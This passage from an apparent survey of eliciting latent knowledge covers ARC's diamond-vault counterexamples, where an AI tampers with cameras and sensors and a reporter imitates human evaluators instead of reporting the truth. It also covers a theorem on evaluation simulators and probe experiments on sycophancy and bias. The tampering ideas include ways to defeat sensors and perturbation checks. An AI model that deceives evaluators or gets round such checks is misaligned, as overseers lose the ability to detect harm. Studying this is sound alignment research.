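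Using several reporters also makes it safer to experiment. If one change to the training accidentally favors the simulator, the other reporters may still report the theft. Christiano and colleagues would vary the penalties on length, running time and use of late variables, along with the networks' architecture and training. They would collect labels from people likely to make different mistakes and add a small amount of data prepared with extreme care. They would also withhold some of the data from the predictor, so that it couldn't infer with certainty what the human evaluators can notice.

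If each of 20 reporters had an independent 10% chance of being truthful, the chance of having at least one truthful reporter would be about 88%. But the chances won't be independent. If the predictor has a very long dictionary, translation is hard for all 20, and they could all be simulators. Varying the penalties helps only if different penalties fail for different reasons.

The rule also makes false alarms more common. If each of the 20 reporters wrongly flags 1% of safe plans, independently of the others, about 18% of safe plans get at least one flag. With 200 reporters, about 87% do, so most safe plans would be rejected.

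According to Christiano and colleagues, the argument for heeding the minority fails if training rewards reporters for saying alarming things or for differing from one another. A reporter could then report tampering to earn the reward, regardless of what the predictor knows. For example, a simulator could earn the reward for being different by using the predictor's state as a random seed, and its alarms would have nothing to do with the diamond. People have to get variety from how they train the reporters, without rewarding disagreement itself.

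Even with this precaution, Christiano and colleagues expected their practical methods to almost certainly fail for large enough predictors that learn or plan while they run. Such a predictor may build a new model of part of the world for each case, and a reporter trained in advance would not have learned to translate that model.

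## Better evaluators, better labels and the limits of training on behavior

The human simulator matches the labels because the labelers reason from the same footage and commands that it reads. If somebody could correctly label cases that would fool an ordinary observer, a simulator of that observer would make mistakes in training, and the truthful reporter would have the lower loss without any penalty on length or running time. But better labels also come from a process of watching and reasoning, and a reporter can learn to imitate that process instead.

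### Labelers who know more

One easy improvement is to have the operator who plans a break-in also label it. In the earlier example, where the camera has 100 software flaws, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the operator thinks of three of them and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of these was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator labels the camera as tampered with, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

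A simulator that searches harder answers correctly. The observer would understand the trick if the operator explained it, so a reporter that reasons as people do can find it by checking every flaw people might think of. Without a penalty on running time, training doesn't discourage this extra search. The reporter then makes mistakes in training only when the predictor hasn't detected the trick, and the truthful reporter makes the same mistakes. Later, the vault's AI may exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows, and this reporter cannot describe what happened.

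People could try to learn the missing facts with help from AI. Several proposals, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, aim to train such helpers safely by repeatedly breaking hard tasks into smaller parts until a person can check each one. Christiano and colleagues think these proposals could fail in many ways, but they assume for the sake of argument that the helpers work and honestly explain what they find.

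ARC's counterexample is that explaining something may take far more computation than learning to predict it. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, people may never learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter can then simulate the best-informed labeler the limit allows, match every label, and still fail to report tampering that relies on something this labeler doesn't know.

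How bad this is depends on how far people's understanding lags behind the predictor's. If the helpers could teach people enough, the labeler would be right about the diamond and a simulator of the labeler would be harmless. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of such a strong labeler might answer every question correctly, or might be too slow or complex for training to favor it, but says that showing this would take a new argument. People need to learn only the facts that a plan could use to hide a theft, which is much less than everything the predictor knows. But a search for plans that look good will tend to find plans that exploit the facts people still lack.

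A third option is to use imitative generalization to give people the predictor's understanding directly, but the resulting Bayes net may have no variable for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think people could still make some progress by looking inside the net and watching how it makes its predictions. They compare this to receiving the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns the code into video. Discovering that code through science might take tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the running simulation might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues can't yet describe how people would recognize the right match in an arbitrary net. If people just search for a match that fits their labels, they may get the human simulator again.

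### Extra sensors and experiments

Labelers can also get better evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses several ways to do this. In one, people install extra microphones, seismographs or cameras and never ask the predictor to forecast the readings. They check these readings before labeling a case, which sometimes reveals tampering that the main camera doesn't show.

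The bad reporter is a simulator that predicts the readings of all the sensors and works out what a person would conclude from the full set. This may take little more computation than simulating a person who has only the camera. The AI might detect the extra sensors, or infer where they are from what people have done before. It can also simulate a sensor without being certain that it exists, by predicting what the sensor would show and what a labeler who saw the reading would conclude. People could remove every mention of the new sensors from the training data, but a model that has learned much about human technology will still predict that people have microphones.

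People could instead place different sensors at random in each case and train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description. They could then ask this model about hundreds of sensors that nobody has built. But every description in training was of a real sensor. If the model can tell that a sensor doesn't exist, it may infer that somebody typed something odd into the dataset, and predict whatever usually follows such an entry. Even if it predicts as though the sensor were real, its answer may be misleading. Suppose the vault's AI finds and tampers with every sensor it can. It would have tampered with a hypothetical microphone too, so the correct prediction of the microphone's readings is the doctored recording.

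Another proposal is to run experiments after the fact. For example, an AI could guide people through building an X-ray machine that shows whether the room is empty. This fails if the tampering also affects the instruments that record the results, or the equipment people use to run the experiment. Using the same sensors and motors as the vault's AI might help, because the AI presumably needs them to work, but it may have built other tools by the time of the experiment. It could also make a sensor's output look innocent to people while hiding the information it needs in the fine detail of the video.

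An AI that designs experiments to reveal tampering could also design one that does the tampering. Its results would look just as alarming in an untouched vault, so they wouldn't show whether the vault had already been tampered with. The Alignment Research Center considers measuring how quickly an experiment can make the vault look suspicious, because revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Its counterexample to this idea assumes that undoing 10N + 100 steps of an AI's tampering takes N steps.

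| State of the vault | Steps needed to make it look suspicious |
|---|---|
| Untouched | About 111 (tamper for 110, undo for 1) |
| After 200 steps of tampering | 10 |
| After 2,100 steps of tampering | 200 |

The test catches the small attempt, but the vault with the most tampering looks safer than the untouched one.

The last proposal in this group compares a plan with slightly changed versions of it. A plan that secretly takes over the camera may start with the same steps as one that does so visibly. If a slight change to a plan would make the camera show something physically impossible, people could reject the plan without understanding how it works. The counterexample is a plan that fails completely after any change. An AI could begin by computing a hash, or short numerical fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions, then install a device that cuts the AI's power if its actions don't match.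 Changing one of those actions would then prevent any tampering, visible or not. More realistically, the same problem could arise in a chaotic environment, where a small early change affects which actions are possible later.

ARC claims only that these failures are possible and says the hopes behind the proposals may hold in practice. Most of its cases require an AI that can tamper with nearly anything people might use to check on it. Against a weaker system, extra sensors seem clearly worthwhile, because the system has to fake more evidence for its plan to succeed. But the sensors don't change which reporter training favors, because they only improve the labeler, and a simulator of the improved labeler still gets a perfect score.

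### Training in simulation

In a simulated vault, a program tracks where the diamond is, so the labels don't depend on anybody's judgment. A reporter that imitates a person watching the simulated footage gives wrong answers whenever the footage is misleading, and training penalizes them. This separates it from a truthful reporter more directly than any other way of getting better labels.

The weak point is that training on simulations may not transfer to the real world. The Alignment Research Center doubts that people can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and expects a predictor trained only on simulations to do worse than one trained on real data. If the predictor trains on both, it may represent real scenes differently from simulated ones. A reporter could then translate faithfully in simulations and imitate the labeler everywhere else. Its answers would still match the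 training labels, because people can check the real cases only by looking at them.

As machine learning progresses, networks that learn to generate scenes could provide much more realistic simulators. But a learned simulator doesn't keep a readable record of where the diamond is. To get correct labels, people would first have to extract the diamond's location from the simulator, which is the same elicitation problem with a different network.

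### From weaker to stronger evaluators

Even if nobody can supply perfect labels, a model might learn from how labels change as evaluators improve. Let H(1) be someone who watches the footage once, H(2) someone who studies it for a day, H(3) someone who also has an AI helper, and so on, each more careful than the last. Suppose H(n) gives correct answers once n is large enough. People could train a reporter on labels from H(1) up to some H(N) and hope that it generalizes to the truth.

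The reporter could also generalize to simulating H(M), an evaluator somewhat better than any in training but still not good enough. If training used H(1) to H(5), for example, the reporter might learn to simulate H(8), which notices everything the first five notice but doesn't know about the transistors. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, simulating some such H(M) is both simpler and faster than translating the truth, and nothing in training favors going beyond it.

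Tagging each label with its evaluator's number, n, should help, because a reporter that always answers as H(8) would do badly on labels that contain H(1)'s mistakes. The reporter has to learn how the answers depend on n, and people can then ask for the answer at a very large n. But the simplest way to fit the tagged data may be to model how people produced it. Nobody has collected labels from evaluator 1,000, so a reporter that models the data this way might treat "1,000" as a typo and predict the label that would accompany such a typo.

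Two small experiments test a version of this idea with tags written in words. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told language models during training what kind of evaluator would judge each answer, then tested the models by describing a better evaluator that had never appeared in training.

The first experiment was about political bias. Another AI model wrote answers to 3,240 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposite sides of a topic. It wrote them from four editorial viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive viewpoint, the progressive request got a strong answer and the conservative request a weak one, and the reverse held under a conservative viewpoint. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on nearly all of these answers. They trained three versions:

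- with the correct description of the viewpoint attached to each request;
- with no description;
- with randomly shuffled descriptions, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference.

At test time, the researchers asked for answers that an unbiased evaluator would approve. An AI grader judged 1,350 new pairs of answers, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

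The second experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, has to say whether it is correct. Each problem comes with a label for how suggestible the evaluator is, from 0% to 100%. The label stands for a number s between 0 and 1.5, and the basic reward is:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
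|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which corresponds to labels from 33% to 100%. The test used a label of 0%. Harris and colleagues ran this experiment with nine seeds per version.

| Result | Untuned model | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
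| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The shuffled labels made almost no difference, so the improvement comes from the labels' content rather than the extra text. In the first experiment, the model trained with correct labels also refused only 0.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% without labels. But it was still less even-handed than the model that had received no training. Training on biased answers lowered the even-handedness score by about 32 points, and the labels recovered 15 of them. Harris and colleagues tested whether labels can limit the damage from biased data, and in this case the labels did. They are cautious about the size of the effect because the model that wrote the training answers and the one that graded the results come from the same family.

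The figures for sums seem to be shares of all problems, since the untuned model's errors and correct answers add up to 100%. About half of the users' answers were wrong, so the untuned model must have agreed with nearly every wrong answer. The runs behind the 21.6% average also differed widely. With correct labels, six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three stayed as sycophantic as the original model.

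The addition experiment is an easy test of extrapolation. Whenever s is below 1, saying "incorrect" about a wrong sum earns more reward than agreeing, and s was below 1 for half of the labels in training. The model could therefore learn to object whenever the label was below about 67% and follow the same rule at 0%, without working out a stricter standard than those used in training. Harris and colleagues also used a label of about 17%, also absent from the training data, to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the choice depended partly on performance outside the training range.

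Neither experiment tests whether a model will report something its evaluators can't find out. The program that set the rewards had the correct answer to every sum, and a person can read two political answers and see whether one is weaker. The untuned Llama model was already fairly even-handed, so the label had to restore an earlier behavior rather than uncover a hidden fact. A closer test would use evaluators who all make the same mistake, then ask the model for the judgment of an evaluator who doesn't make it.

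The results bear a little on the worry about typing errors. Both test labels described evaluators that did not appear in training, and the models mostly behaved as if the descriptions were accurate. Harris and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model would use a label only as a clue to which real evaluator is judging it, and so disregard a description of a hypothetical evaluator. They expect the model to treat the label as at least partly true, since even a little information helps when it is uncertain about the evaluator, but they are unsure. A small model fine-tuned on sums probably doesn't infer how people made its dataset. A much more capable predictor might, and ARC's counterexample is about such a predictor.

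### The weather reporter

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues gives a precise reason why answers alone may not be enough to select an honest reporter. Its proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and for a utility that measures how well the agent does. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding.

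The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It sees a question Q and reported measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then gives an answer D. The variable Y is whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so arrows run from Y to them. Neither the AI nor its developers see the sunshine, so no arrow runs from Y to D or to the utility U. The developers can check an answer about the reported temperature against the report, but they can only reward an answer about sunshine for matching what they infer from the measurements.

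The diagram also describes what happens when circumstances change. If the reports came from a hotter country, for instance, the average temperature might rise from 10°C to 20°C. Friedl and colleagues call each such set of probabilities a distribution. A policy specifies how to answer each question given each report, and an agent is a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution. An agent is *robustly capable* if the policy it assigns to each distribution earns the highest possible expected utility under that distribution, and robustly capable *on the training distributions* if this holds for the training distributions.

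Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, but the developers check answers about wind against another station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops reporting the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

### When honest answers are true

Two definitions compare the agent's answer with the world and with the agent's own model of the world:

- An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y.
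- An answer is *honest* if no other value of Y is more probable according to the agent's own model, given what the agent has seen.

An agent whose model gives sunshine a 60% chance is honest if it answers "sunny," even if the day turns out to be cloudy.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two soccer referees who each make an honest but wrong offside call. The first relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call they got wrong. This referee lacked information, but nobody who knew only the same things could have done better. The second has a bad model of the world, believing that somebody has bribed assistants who are in fact always right, and so overrules a correct call.

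When neither problem is present, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that if what an agent sees settles the value of Y with probability 1, then above some level of capability its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. They measure capability by regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent with low regret under every distribution must have a nearly correct model of its environment, with errors at most proportional to the regret. For example, if the error is at most five times the regret and the regret is 0.05, the agent gives the true value a probability of at least 0.75, so its best guess is correct.

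This result covers almost all environments where the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects its utility only directly, not by changing anything else the utility depends on. The vault may not qualify, since a "no" from the reporter leads people to reject a plan. The requirement that the agent's information settle the answer is also demanding, and the weather reporter usually wouldn't meet it.

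Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even without that requirement. If a video review always catches the referee's mistakes and the referee earns a point for each correct call, the referee does best by making whichever call seems most likely to be correct. Economists and statisticians have studied similar schemes, such as scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. But these schemes require knowing what happened, and they depend on continued rewards. ELK requires an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody can check the answer and no reward follows.

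### The theorem and its proof

In the last part of the model, an evaluator E judges the agent's answers. The evaluator makes its own best guess about Y from what it can see, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluation simulator always gives that guess. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The training distributions don't include every possible distribution.
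2. The reward in training follows the evaluator's best guess.
3. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some on at least one other distribution.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Under these conditions, the strategy *may* produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

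The proof compares two possible goals. One rewards the agent for giving the answer most likely to be true given what it sees, and the other rewards it for matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same policies are best for both goals. Suppose the evaluator calls any day above 15°C sunny, and every such day in the training reports was sunny. An agent that predicts the weather and an agent that predicts the evaluator's answer then give the same answers and earn the same reward. In a country with warm, rainy days, the measurements may indicate clouds, in which case the first agent reports clouds while the second still answers "sunny."

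Suppose an agent pursues the second goal under every distribution and has a correct model of the world. Its policies are optimal on the training distributions, so it counts as robustly capable there. A strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on those distributions may therefore produce it. This step follows from the definition of indifference. The proof adds that a fully competent evaluation simulator exists and that no amount of error-free feedback counts against it.

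The same reasoning applies to every improved evaluator in this section. An operator, a labeler with AI helpers or a panel with 50 sensors could each replace E, and the conclusion would hold as long as that evaluator is wrong under some distribution outside training. If the evaluator is never wrong, the theorem doesn't apply, but a simulator of it isn't dangerous either.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If a robustly capable agent can predict some of these mistakes, it must be an evaluation simulator, because honest answers earn less reward. Such label errors therefore make the failure certain rather than just possible, at least for an agent that fully maximizes its reward.

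### Strategies that aren't indifferent

In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues make the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem needs the fourth condition, because a training method can depend only on behavior and still inherently favor some agents over others that behave identically. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of training by small adjustments, learn simpler functions first. If so, ordinary training already favors some agents, though nobody has shown that it favors honest ones.

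The formal definition makes indifference depend partly on what the developers know. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A training method that always produces the same agent still meets this condition as long as the developers can't rule out either agent. If someone proved that a method favors honest agents, the theorem would no longer apply to it.

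Friedl and colleagues give the example of a strategy that isn't indifferent because it keeps training until an agent reaches some level of capability. This rules out weak agents, but it doesn't help choose between an honest agent and an equally capable evaluation simulator. A penalty on program length or running time can favor one of them, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a penalty. But the theorem doesn't support it either, because the penalty breaks the indifference whether it favors the honest agent or the simulator.

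The theorem's framework cannot be used to determine which one that would be, because it treats an agent as a rule that assigns policies to distributions and ignores the program's length and the number of steps it takes. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and they ignore differences in computing power. They suggest using interpretability methods to provide some of the training feedback, so that the reward would depend on what happens inside the agent as well as on its answers.

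## What experiments on language models show

An experiment on a language model must meet three conditions to bear on whether training produces a truthful reporter or a human simulator. The model must represent both the truth and the labeler's view, since otherwise there is only one of them to find. The test must include cases where the two differ. The researchers must train the reporter only on cases where the two agree, as people would have to do with the vault, because labels from any other case would determine which reporter training produces.

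In most of these experiments the reporter is a linear probe. It takes the activations from one layer of the model, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is high enough.

### Holding out one kind of question

Christiano proposed an early test of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). The test trains a model that has already learned to predict English and French text to answer questions in English about French sentences. People label its answers about grammar and the literal meaning of words, which they can look up, but not its answers about tone. The model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers then check whether its answers about tone are accurate.

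Christiano guessed that training on two categories wouldn't be enough. He had more hope for a version that also rewards plausible answers about tone, which people can judge to some extent without knowing French. For example, they can tell that a definition of *en colère* doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. A model could then do well in training by either telling the truth about tone or bluffing well. Telling the truth might be easier to learn, since the model already has to do so about grammar and definitions. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

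In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a skeptic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Christiano thought strict enough checks might leave only a few separate ways of answering, one of them truthful. The skeptic expected a continuous range, from complete honesty to answers that are coherent but often wrong, and expected nothing in training to favor the honest end.

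The proposal trains and tests on the right cases, but Christiano didn't expect models like GPT-3 to tell people what they want to hear. If such a model failed, it would more likely be because it had ordinary trouble with a new kind of question. A model might also succeed too easily, because the text it learns from contains many honest explanations of French and little skillful bluffing about it. He thought a network that plays StarCraft and has to explain the game would be a better test.

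### Finding truth by consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), appends "Yes" and then "No" to each question and records the model's activations both times. It subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then looks for a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low value of

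(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is smaller when the probe is more confident. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always gives 0.5 scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time across ten datasets and five of the six models that Burns and colleagues tested. (They left out the sixth because it had trained on most of the datasets.) Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. In another test, wrong answers earlier in the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. The model's internal states seem to have carried correct answers that its output did not give, though Burns and colleagues add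 that correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop.

None of this separates the truth from the labeler's view. The score measures agreement with accepted answers to questions about film reviews, news topics and everyday facts, so a probe for what people generally believe would do about as well.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can pass the consistency test without detecting knowledge. The probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question mentions a cat. If it gives the "Yes" version probability 1 and the "No" version probability 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, it is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The proof establishes that such probes exist, but not that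 training finds them or that a linear probe can express them.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed that contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's knowledge in its activations without labels, can find an unrelated feature instead. In one experiment, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of film reviews, and CCS and two simpler methods were run on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. The two simpler methods and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews by the added word.

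A version closer to the human simulator adds the opinion of a character, Alice, whom the prompt describes as an expert that everyone copies. Her stated opinion of each review is random. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion accurately but mostly failed to predict whether the review was positive. The activations clustered by Alice's opinion, and within those clusters by the actual sentiment, so the model represented both.

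In a subtler version, the prompt contains examples in which Alice answers correctly except when the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it doesn't include her opinion on the text being classified. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for texts about companies and the correct answer for all other texts. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods usually gave the correct topic.

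Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the film-review test may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end, rather than represent Alice's opinion. They still expect stricter consistency tests to have a similar problem, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, which are also consistent. Their experiments train without labels on data where Alice is often wrong, rather than only on cases where truth and opinion agree. The results therefore show which feature is most prominent, but not how a probe trained on correct labels would extend to new cases. A labeled probe did work well in all of their experiments.

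### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained probes on labels and tested them on cases where the model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". One such mistake is to treat the largest city in a region as its capital.

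The researchers trained probes on up to 4,000 examples with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to prompts with Bob. The correct answer and the model's output are the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn either, but they differ in Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance gap between probes for Bob's answers and probes for Alice's.

In a harder test, researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

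| Method | Training examples | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best labeled probe | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

CCS doesn't need labels, so it can train on questions that nobody can answer, but adding those questions made it much worse. When it worked on Alice's questions, it rarely followed the model's output on Bob's. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, especially in later layers, where they sometimes matched the model's wrong output.

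Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's. This is close to ARC's idea of penalizing a reporter for using what the predictor computes late. It worked here, but that may be because of how the researchers made the models. They mostly fine-tuned by making a small change to the weights of a model that already had much of the relevant knowledge, so the model may still work out the correct answer first and replace it with the mistaken one in later layers.

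These experiments come closer to meeting the three conditions than the earlier ones, but they test the truth against the model's output rather than against Bob's view. Alice and Bob disagree about many of the training examples, so Alice's labels already rule out Bob's rule. Both rules would fit the labels only if the training set were limited to cities about which Alice and Bob agree, such as capitals that are also the largest city in their region. The probe might then have learned "is the largest city," and no choice of layer would obviously prevent this.

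### Students that copy their supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeler with a weaker model. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger "student" model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by how far the student closed the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. If the small model were right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student would have closed half the gap.

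Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model to predict which answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10%. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident answers raised typical recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest supervisor.

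The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, though they had more capacity to learn them.

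Burns and colleagues doubt that this last, seemingly encouraging result will carry over to people supervising stronger models. Their large models may have had no ready representation of what a small model would get wrong, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior well. So they tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's label as somebody's opinion, followed by "What do you think?"

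| Share of the gap recovered | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | About 20% | About 80% |
| Supervisor's label in the question | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The students learned the supervisor's label, which was now the easiest thing to learn. The confidence term still helped on several tasks, so the 4.6% is an average over very uneven results.

A simpler experiment on linear probes gave the same result. The supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce it exactly, and the student hardly improved on it. When the researchers instead produced the same number of errors by flipping correct labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels because it could not predict the errors.

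Making the truth easier to find had the opposite effect. Harris and colleagues note that in the same study, unsupervised training on task-related data before training on the weak labels reliably improved recovery. So in these experiments, what a model learned from flawed labels depended heavily on whether the truth or the supervisor's answer was easier for it to represent.

Unlike the vault example, where ARC's argument applies even to perfect labels, this setup uses weak labels that contain errors, so training rewards imitating the supervisor. The errors make the students' success more impressive, and their failure when the question includes the label less surprising. A direct test of ARC's argument would put the supervisor's opinion in the question but train only on questions where that opinion is correct.

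### Unsupervised training after 2025

Later work made label-free methods much stronger. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on its own labels. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a version trained on Anthropic's production labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

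This is useful for training assistants, but the experiments didn't test whether the labels reflect the truth or what people believe. Labels that reflect a common misconception could also be logically consistent and easy to predict, especially for a model that learned from people who hold it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on less convenient data. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, which are trained on simple questions with reliable labels in the hope that they will also work on harder ones. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. A labeler would rarely get these wrong, so the truth and the labeler's opinion agree throughout training. This makes it one of the published tests closest to the vault.

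In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school math problem. The researchers added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Accuracy fell for all methods, and for most by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement lowers accuracy the most because it is the most prominent of these features inside the model.

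The second test used statements collected by a fact-checking website, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. With prompts about political leaning, every method's outputs mostly matched the political labels. Nearly every method's outputs still matched those labels more closely than the accuracy labels when the prompt was about accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes. Even the probe trained on number comparisons, with no political content, tracked political leaning.

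That result could be due to gaps in the model's knowledge. Checking a politician's claim often takes specific knowledge that a model with 8 billion parameters may not have, and no probe can detect the truth about a claim if the model doesn't represent it. This objection applies less to the math test, because the same methods did better on the same problems without the character.

The researchers also found that a method's scores rarely show when it has found no relevant information. They mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, and measured how much of the spread in each method's scores came from the math. A method that was equally confident about both would get 50%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method got less than 60%, including some that ranked the math solutions well. A probe may therefore give a confident answer about the diamond in the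 vault without having found any information about it.

Examples of tampering would also be rare in practice, so another test measured how well the methods separated malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method that used this data scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The number-comparison probe, which doesn't use the data, scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. So a probe trained on a few simple, reliable labels sometimes works surprisingly well on very different tasks. Combining such labels with unsupervised training, or combining many probes, helped in some tests but not others.

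### Probes tested against characters and persuasion

Several studies from 2026 test what a truth probe measures when a model plays a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on plain true and false statements to models speaking as characters from the past. The researchers also trained a second probe to separate claims that people of an era believed from claims they would have considered false. The two probes point in almost unrelated directions in activation space.

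This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can represent the truth separately from other people's beliefs, as the argument requires. It also suggests that a probe trained on modern facts will distinguish them from old beliefs. But modern people also believe modern facts, and the vault's labelers would be modern people. The researchers add that their truth probe may partly detect how coherent or likely a statement is.

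*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether eight existing probes and a new one can recover a model's normal answers while the model plays a character who denies basic facts. The researchers ask the model each question five times in its usual role and keep only the questions it answers consistently and correctly. They train the new probe on elementary facts and on answers that contradict those facts because the instructions demand it. This breaks the link between what is true and what the prompt asks for, which could otherwise let the probe learn the wrong thing. The method works because someone knows the elementary facts and can supply both kinds of answer.

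A probe's reading can also change when a user pushes back. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it to the same questions after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept. The paper cites similar evidence from conversations between two models, in which one model's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

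One possible explanation is that the user changed the model's belief, in which case a probe for its beliefs should move. The other is that the probe learned to detect the answer the model is about to give, as some late-layer probes did in the quirky models. A frozen probe alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the model's belief and its answer change together. In either case, if the user is wrong, the probe becomes a less reliable guide to the truth.

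### Models that explain activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and Chua (2025) trained a newer kind of reporter, a whole language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles could recover facts that the other model had learned in fine-tuning and that didn't appear in the text it was reading, even though the oracles were never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

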